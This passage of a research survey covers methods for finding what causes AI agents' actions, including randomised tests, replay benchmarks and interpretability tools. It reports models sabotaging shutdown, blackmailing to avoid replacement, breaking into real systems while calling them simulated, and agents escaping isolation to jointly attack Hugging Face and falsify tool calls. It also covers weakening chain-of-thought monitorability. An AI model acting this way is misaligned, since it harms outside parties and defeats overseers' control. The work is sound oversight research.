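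They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name. On average, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified, for example, led to rejection. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression, not from resampling, and the relationship was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

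The method of Bürger and colleagues can detect omissions but not false claims of influence, so a model that named every input in the prompt would get a perfect score. Even if an input appears to have no effect on the correct answer, a claim that it influenced the model can't be ruled false, because the input may have pushed the model towards some other answer.

### How much weight the reasoning can bear

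Reading an agent's reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that in almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. But a monitor can succeed without a full list of what caused the agent's actions. For example, it may catch an agent planning to cheat on a test even if the agent never states in its reasoning which part of the context gave it the idea.

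There is also evidence that some decisions come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written a word. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. Early preferences can still change, though. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. An auditor could then learn little from the second half about how the model had made its choice.

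The more a model can work out without writing, the more an input can affect its actions without appearing in its written reasoning. This ability is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the properties that make models possible to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links the ability to reason without writing to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict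 text, and expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

This weakens the case for applying the lock-file results to the strongest models, because the small models in that experiment couldn't do the task reliably without writing out their reasoning. It doesn't show that the strongest models ignore the reasoning they do write. An auditor can start by turning the reasoning off, if the system allows it, and checking whether the agent takes the same action. If it does, the action didn't require the written reasoning, although the reasoning may still have influenced it.

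Developers may be able to counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to include as much information as possible about its output in its reasoning, which made the model's behaviour easier to predict on three safety tests. This doesn't fully meet an auditor's needs, because reasoning such as "I will refund 84 euros" predicts the refund perfectly without mentioning the note.

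## Finding the cause of a behaviour that recurs across runs

Suppose the shop finds that its agent refunds about half of all late parcels, including many that don't qualify. Rerunning one of these cases can explain that refund but not the overall rate. To explain the rate, the developer has to vary the features of the situation over many runs and estimate how much each feature changes the outcome on average.

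Past runs are a poor substitute for testing the effect of tone, because customers with very late parcels also tend to write angrier messages. If a coin flip decides the tone of each test ticket, any other difference between the angry and calm tickets is due to chance.

### The average effect of a feature

For ticket $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if the agent would issue a refund with the feature present and 0 if it wouldn't, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for the feature absent. Each run reveals only one of the two. The average effect is the mean of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ over all tickets, and with random assignment a simple difference between refund rates estimates it:

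$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,x_i=1} Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,x_i=0} Y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if ticket $i$ had the feature, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of tickets with and without it.

The developer can randomise several features in the same runs. For example, 400 test tickets could vary in whether the context includes the note about praise and whether the customer sounds angry, with 100 tickets for each combination.

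| Refunds per 100 tickets | Calm ticket | Angry ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 30 | 32 |
| With the note | 70 | 68 |

The note raises the refund rate from 31% to 69%, an average effect of 38 points. Anger has an average effect of zero, because the rate is 50% for both tones. All 400 runs count towards both estimates, so testing the second feature took no extra runs.

But half of these parcels were six days late and half were eleven days late, and the policy allows refunds only from the tenth day. Sorting the same runs by delay gives a different picture of anger:

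| Refunds per 100 tickets | Calm ticket | Angry ticket | Effect of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days late, no refund due | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Eleven days late, refund due | 80 | 55 | −25 |
| All tickets | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Anger makes the agent pay customers who aren't owed a refund and refuse some who are. A developer who saw only the average would miss both faults. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If 80% of tickets concerned parcels six days late, anger would raise the overall refund rate by 15 points. Choosing the subgroups in advance is best, because testing many of them produces false alarms, just as testing many components does.

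### What makes a shopping agent choose a product

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on shopping agents. The agent chose one product to buy from a page of eight, arranged in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, such as staplers and toothpaste. They randomly shuffled the products' positions, assigned the tags "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining", and changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

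A plain difference in rates is awkward here because the products compete, so anything that helps one hurts the other seven. Allouah and colleagues instead fitted a conditional logit model, in which each product $j$ has a score $V_j$ and the agent chooses it with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_k}}$$

The score adds up the effects of the product's features:

$$V_j = \beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{tags}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_{\text{reviews}} \ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \theta_j$$

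The last term, $\theta_j$, covers whatever else makes the product attractive, such as its brand. The next table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row follows from the published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
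| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

These effects have the same direction in all three models, but the effects of position don't. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply these rates for the top row:

| Top-row position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
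|---|---|---|---|
| First column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Fourth column | 15% | 12% | 17% |

All three models choose products in the top row more often than those in the bottom row. But moving a product from the first column to the second more than doubles its chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 and cuts it by two-thirds with GPT-4.1. Averaged over the three models, the move lowers that chance by about five points, which is roughly right for Gemini but badly wrong for the other two.

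The "Sponsored" tag has a negative direct effect, meaning that it lowers a product's odds of being chosen when the product's position is held fixed. But sellers usually pay for sponsorship to get a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tag multiplies a product's odds of being chosen over any given competitor by 0.87, while moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies them by 3.4. The total effect of buying an advert could therefore be strongly positive.

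In further tests, the position effects persisted when the agent received a plain text list instead of an image of the page, so they don't come only from how the model reads images. An instruction to ignore position hardly reduced them. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a developer who has measured such effects should measure them again after every model update.

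Allouah and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one product's description, then repeated 200 trials with the same shuffles as before. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Few sellers would see a gain close to the average, because the share did not change significantly in three-quarters of the combinations of category and model, and it rose by 23.6 points in one.

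### ABxLab

ABxLab is a tool that edits web pages before an agent reads them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 17 models in more than 80,000 runs. The agent had two product pages open and had to put one of the products in the cart. The tests used 50 pairs of products and ten nudges, short messages meant to steer a choice, such as "This product is a best seller!". Each nudge appeared on the first product, on the second, or on neither. Thirty people faced the same choices for comparison.

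| Change in the chance of being chosen, in points | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | +7.8 | +9.0 | +0.7 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | Not tested |

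GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought whatever it saw first, so the other features had little effect on its choices. Across the 17 models, the mean effect of being seen first was about +5 points, close to the figure for people. Someone who read only the means would conclude that agents and people respond to order in much the same way.

The columns differ in how well they identify a cause. Cherep and colleagues assigned the nudges themselves, but their main experiment used the products' existing ratings and prices. A higher-rated product may also have a better description, which could explain why agents chose it. To isolate the effect of price, they edited the pages so that both products cost the same. The preference for the originally cheaper product then largely disappeared, which suggests that the agents had responded to the price itself. Cherep and colleagues did not run an equivalent test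 for ratings. However, Allouah and colleagues changed ratings at random, and their agents also preferred higher ones, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

The effect of a nudge depended on what else distinguished the products. For GPT-5, the effect was 21.7 points when the ratings were equal and 53.3 points when the researchers also equalised the prices of the same pairs. Instructions mattered even more. Telling the agent that the user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of expert endorsements, while telling it that the user values such recommendations made it follow the endorsements almost every time. An average effect therefore applies to the situations in the experiment, so a developer should vary the features over the range the agent meets in practice.

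### Why agents resist shutdown

When an agent repeatedly misbehaves, people often ask whether it was pursuing an aim of its own or misunderstood what the user wanted. Researchers can test this by setting up conditions in which the agent would behave differently under each explanation, since they can't randomly assign it an intention.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 such trials on 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. How often they did so depended on how clearly and strongly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction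 when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. The team built a similar test in which asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version and counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately.

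| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user says that allowing the shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Wording without the priority rule, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

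In the 93% of runs outside the first row's 7%, the model often just tried to submit its answers early or save its work, without sabotaging the shutdown.

The result with the priority rule shows that whatever caused the resistance was too weak to override a clear instruction. It doesn't show that confusion was the cause, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a clear instruction. The new wording also told the model to keep asking for problems, since some runs had failed only because the model thought it should comply by doing nothing. That addition may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

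If the model valued its own survival, the threat of replacement should have lowered compliance. It didn't, but the priority rule was already producing full compliance, so a small effect would have been hard to see. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would be a more sensitive test.

The most informative edit moved the shutdown to the end. The model still faced a shutdown, but one that no longer interfered with its task, and it stopped resisting even without a priority rule. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of this version and of the two versions with the priority rule. This is strong evidence that the conflict with the task triggered the resistance, at least in this test.

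The team also found that in 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This fits the idea that Gemini was confused, but without the figure for compliant runs, we can't tell whether the suspicion made resistance more likely.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. When the DeepMind team ran Palisade's wording in its own test, it worked less well than the team's wording, so phrasing explains part of the disagreement. The two sides are now fairly close, and the title of Palisade's paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

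How worrying this is remains in dispute. Critics of the DeepMind team's reading point out that staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so an agent that resists shutdown in order to finish its work is doing what they fear, even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake. They expect a specific instruction to stop the behaviour it names but not other unwanted behaviour that would also help with the task. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the rule about shutdown and checking whether it resists other obstacles, such as a loss of access to its files.

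### Conditions that researchers set and statements that models make

The blackmail scenario from the section on written reasoning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. Anthropic varied two conditions: whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's goal, and whether the company was about to replace the agent. Most models still blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement without a goal conflict, even though the emails said the new model had the same goals. When neither condition was present, no model did. Because Anthropic set these conditions, the differences show that the threat of replacement could lead to blackmail without a goal conflict, but they don't show how. In their reasoning, some models treated their own survival as important, while others argued that replacing them would be bad for the company or doubted the description of the new model.

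Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it wrote that the scenario was real than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the model itself produced the statements. Believing that the scenario was real may have made blackmail more likely, or a model already moving towards blackmail may have been less likely to question the setting. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same.

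### Rerunning real break-ins

In 2026, Anthropic tried to find out why Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up left the models connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of a simulation, because they regularly said so in their reasoning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew this claim, stating that Anthropic should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

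For the second report, researchers went back to points shortly before or during the harmful actions, edited the context and let the model continue. The table shows how often it then acted against the outside systems.

| Model | Edit | Reruns in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| | A line stating that the system is on the public internet | 0% |
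| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | The company made to look fictitious | 100% |
| | Reasoning starts with a neutral sentence | 86% |
| | Reasoning starts by saying that the situation is real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing a business that is years old | 67% |
| | A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

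For the internal model, "went on" means it didn't back off within ten actions. The 0% for Mythos 5 covers only its original plan, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The three models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 had already said that its target was real, and further evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The internal model stopped reliably when its own reasoning asserted that the situation was real. Mythos 5 is the most troubling case, because casting doubt on its stated justification, that it was in a simulation, did not change what it did. Signs of reality just before it committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted at the same rate.

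These reruns are much better evidence than the July reading, but they have gaps. The line about the public internet told Mythos 5 a fact, but it was so pointed that the model may also have taken it as a warning to stop. The neutral sentence is a useful placebo because it shows that writing the start of the model's reasoning can raise the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, even without mentioning reality. All the reruns kept the earlier part of the run, including any harmful actions, so they can't show how the model would have behaved from the start. When a rerun lasted several steps, another Claude model invented the tool outputs.

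The reruns also changed how Anthropic read the original run, in which the internal model recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, so the original ending may have been lucky rather than a sign of a firm limit on what the model would do.

Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% when three more of its own turns followed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Perhaps the reminder had less effect because it was further back in the context, whatever came after it. Putting three turns of unrelated text after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations.

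The claim that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way rests mostly on other evidence. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had called the evidence real in about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the copies had to give a verdict, whereas the original model didn't discuss the matter in 27% of its actions. Still, it described the outputs as simulated in 72% of its actions, which is hard to reconcile with the copies' verdicts.

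It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 privately knew that its surroundings were real. When researchers paused the run and asked about harm, it acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note. The researchers changed the wording themselves, so they know it caused the difference, but not which answer was sincere. They also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into text. At 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because such translations can be made up.

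In later simulated versions of the test, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said something about the situation was fake. In the blackmail study, however, models were more likely to act harmfully when they said the scenario was real. These opposite correlations are a good reason not to infer a belief's effect from what models say about it in one kind of test.

### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

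METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a much larger incident, with fewer ways to test causes. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages during a security test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, so it couldn't rerun them under other conditions.

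METR concludes from records of what the agents wrote and did that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, in which case an answer would have been little use. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a result obtained the wrong way. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection, although its transcript ended soon afterwards. These details fit together well, and the conclusion is plausible, but agents can misstate their reasons. The agents were also reading each other's messages, so a consistent story across hundreds of them is weaker support than it seems.

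The records are stronger evidence for how the attack spread. Messages have authors, readers and approximate times, so METR could trace a discovery from one agent to the next. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, most of them after others had reported progress. This sequence doesn't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the messages.

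Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Anthropic measured a similar problem in one of its monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. An auditor who delegates the reading to a model should therefore run that model both with and without the agent's explanations.

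METR also concludes that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents that first went looking usually had such tasks, but this is again only a correlation. One of Anthropic's reruns offers some indirect support: when researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. A direct test for the OpenAI agents would assign solvable and impossible tasks at random and compare how often the agents cheat. A second test could tell half of the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer, which was true. If worry about the scorer caused the interest in Hugging Face, that interest should largely disappear in the agents that were told. When METR investigated, OpenAI had deactivated the main model, and its own researchers had no access to it either.

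## Checking whether an attribution is right

METR could not rerun the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could not test its explanation of their behaviour. Auditors who can rerun an agent still need to check their explanations, because an edit can change more than they intended and a small sample can mislead. Researchers have used four standards to check such explanations.

| Standard | Test in the refund case | What a pass proves |
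|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | People read the run and also blame the note about praise | The explanation looks right to a reader |
| Recovery of a planted cause | The auditor plants a note known to cause refunds, and the method finds it | The method can find causes of that kind |
| Prediction of a new edit | The auditor predicts that refunds will fall if the note praises accurate delivery estimates instead, then makes that edit | The explanation holds beyond the evidence that suggested it |
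| Repair of the failure | The auditor changes one action, and the agent no longer ends up issuing the refund | That change is enough to prevent the failure |

An attribution can meet one standard and fail another. For example, most readers of the refund log would probably blame the customer's complaint, so a correct attribution to the note could disagree with every human label.

### Finding the cause by reading

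*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of records of failed runs by teams of agents. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each record, and a model reads the record and tries to name the same agent and step. The best method in the paper found the step in about 25% of the algorithm-generated runs and 9% of the hand-crafted ones. Models found the step more often when they read the record one step at a time, and the agent more often when they read it all at once.

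The decisive step is defined as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this definition depends on what would have happened if the step had been corrected, yet the models identify the step from the transcript without trying the correction. Qian and colleagues' annotators also worked only from the record.

There may also be more than one reasonable answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines another benchmark, TRAIL, which has 143 annotated agent runs. In 81% of them, the annotators marked more than one error, and the average was four. A benchmark that accepts only one step would mark a model wrong for choosing any of the other errors.

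### The last-step shortcut

Naagarajan and Streif also found that a rule can score well without using the content of a run. They ran agents on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and compared the labelled step with the last step of each failed run.

| Agent and task | Always naming the last step | Method that reads the agent's internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
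| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shop | 96% | 12% |

The rule does well because of how the researchers labeled the failures. After each step, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. If an action made that impossible, they labeled it the decisive step. But in most failures no action did, and the agent gave up while the task was still possible. They then labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B.

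On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best of three simple rules (always naming the first, middle or last step) was right 44% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 42.5% of the time because these runs were short. The last-step rule therefore reflects a labelling convention and is weak evidence of how agents fail.

*ReplayRCA* cites the 67–96% range as a result about existing benchmarks in general, but it comes from these three groups of runs. On Who&When, always naming the last step is right in only 12% of the hand-crafted runs, and always naming the first is right in 16% of the algorithm-generated ones. Even these modest figures change how good the published results look. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's lift:

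$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best simple rule}$$

The original Who&When methods all beat random guessing. But on the hand-crafted runs, the best of them found 8.6% of the steps, fewer than the 12.1% found by always naming the last step. On the algorithm-generated runs, the best original method scored 25.4%, about the same as always naming the second step (26.0%). Some later systems do better than these rules. RAFFLES reached 51.6% on the algorithm-generated runs, and six of the ten published results that Naagarajan and Streif checked clearly beat the best of their three rules.

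A low score can also mean that a model's answers and the labels are based on different definitions of the cause. On Llama-3.1-8B's airline failures, a judge model initially matched only 41% of the labels. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that the decisive step was the point where the agent gave up, it matched 85%. It had been searching for an early mistake, which is what many auditors would want. Its new score is still three points below that of the last-step rule.

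### When two causes leave the same records

Better reading can't solve every case. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, state a limit that applies to any method that only observes an agent. If two possible causes are equally likely beforehand, the chance of blaming the wrong one is at least

$$\frac{1 - TV}{2}$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how much the records from the two causes differ. It is 0 if both produce the same records with the same probabilities, and 1 if their records never overlap.

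Suppose the shop's agent always retrieves two notes, and one of them raises the refund rate from 20% to 70%. If the logs look the same whichever note is responsible, $TV$ is 0 and an auditor who reads them can do no better than a coin toss. More logs would help only if the two cases produced at least slightly different logs. Deleting each note in turn would show which one raises the rate.

### Planted causes

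If researchers plant the cause of a failure themselves, they know the right answer. Who&When Pro (2026) labels failures this way. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its 12,326 labels come from repeating a run exactly up to a chosen step and then injecting one error. However, it has no replay certificate.

Methods that work on planted causes don't always work as well on natural ones. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for making a model's written reasoning more faithful. The method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints, but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

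Planted causes may be easier to notice than ordinary ones. In one kind of test, researchers train a model to hide a secret word and ask an auditor to find it. Tools that read the model's internal activity often find the word because it shows up there but not in the prompt. The note about praise would not stand out in this way, since it is an ordinary part of the context.

### Repairing the failure

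*ReplayRCA* tests a diagnosis by trying out the change it proposes. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. A model reads a complete failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. The benchmark then restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue.

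The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. To allow for this, the benchmark also runs a placebo, which restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action. With $t$ for the chosen step, $a'$ for the new action, $a_t$ for the original one, and $Y_j$ equal to 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score is

$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

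To make the comparison fairer, the benchmark repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the original exactly. It also removes or shortens free text in the new action, so the diagnosing model can't simply send the agent instructions.

One example shows why the placebo matters. An agent paid a customer the right compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email about it. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure.

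| Proposed correction | Models | Successes with the correction | Successes with the placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up one of the customer's orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

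Repeating step 42 unchanged led to success three times out of five, probably because the agent had to write its email again and often wrote a better one. Without this placebo, an irrelevant change at that step could have looked like a partial repair.

The full test used 62 failures. The agents had failed these tasks repeatedly, and they rarely recovered when restarted early in the run. But when the benchmark restarted them at random steps and repeated their original actions, they succeeded 28% of the time. The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points on average (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the test doesn't establish a ranking. There were five failures that no model repaired.

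The last-step shortcut was much less useful here. When *ReplayRCA* required GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, the model's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Agreement with other models was also a poor guide. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step most often but ranked eighth at repairing failures.

Individual diagnoses are less reliable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. With only five continuations, the example's result of 3 successes against 0 has a p-value of about 0.17, so an auditor investigating one incident would need more repetitions. Two-thirds of the failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so failures by stronger agents may be easier or harder to diagnose.

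### Why a repair may miss the cause

Suppose an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. *ReplayRCA* gives credit for making the agent read the policy at step 5 and for making it pay the right amount at step 40. Either correction prevents the failure, but only the first fixes the original mistake.

A repair may be even weaker evidence of which input was responsible. In the refund case, replacing the refund call with a delivery estimate would prevent most wrongful refunds whether the agent had acted because of the note about praise, the customer's tone or a misread policy. To test the note, the auditor has to edit it and let the agent choose again.

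A failed repair doesn't disprove a diagnosis. If the agent has made two independent mistakes, correcting one leaves the other, and the task still fails. Repairing a single action is therefore useful to an operator who wants to know where to step in, but it can miss some causes of the failure.

### CHIVE: testing explanations with new edits

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do after a new edit. To test this on natural behaviour, they built a system called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

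1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% come from collections of examples with tools or system prompts.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question to identify the behaviour, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
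3. **Investigate.** An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study gives 30 new answers, and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weakly supported ones.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function, "randomNum", with two parameters, "max" and "min". When called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it returned 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently misled it, although the code showed what the function did.

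In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. When the investigator changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing the channel. An auditor who read only the user's request would have missed this cause.

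An investigation for the evaluation cost about $1.90, not counting running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as the right answers for their tests. They don't assume that the explanations from the investigations are complete or correct.

### Tools that read internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three interpretability tools, which help people examine what happens inside a model. All three read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, each with a short label.

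In the test, a predictor model reads a transcript and a proposed edit and estimates the chance that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The test excludes edits with effects in between. The predictor can use one of the tools up to five times or rely on the transcript alone. The table gives AUROC scores for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

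| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The results were similar with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with more tool calls, and with other ways of prompting the predictor. Some of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracles and the natural-language autoencoder, so they are less likely to have tested the tools half-heartedly.

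The predictor, Opus, did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer for 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually to "no effect". This lowered its accuracy on the edits that mattered from 73% to 63% and raised it on the others from 74% to 81%.

The descriptions usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a claim that one caused the other. A judge model found such a claim for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. In the Twitch case, the descriptions suggested that Gemma was naming famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default value would make no difference, though it had been right when it used the transcript alone.

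The test allowed the tools only to read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that changing activations is uninformative about causes.

### Would the tools do better on serious misconduct?

Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports on a model's safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their negative result may not apply to that use. Most of the behaviours CHIVE found were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More complex behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, whereas their test averaged over all cases.

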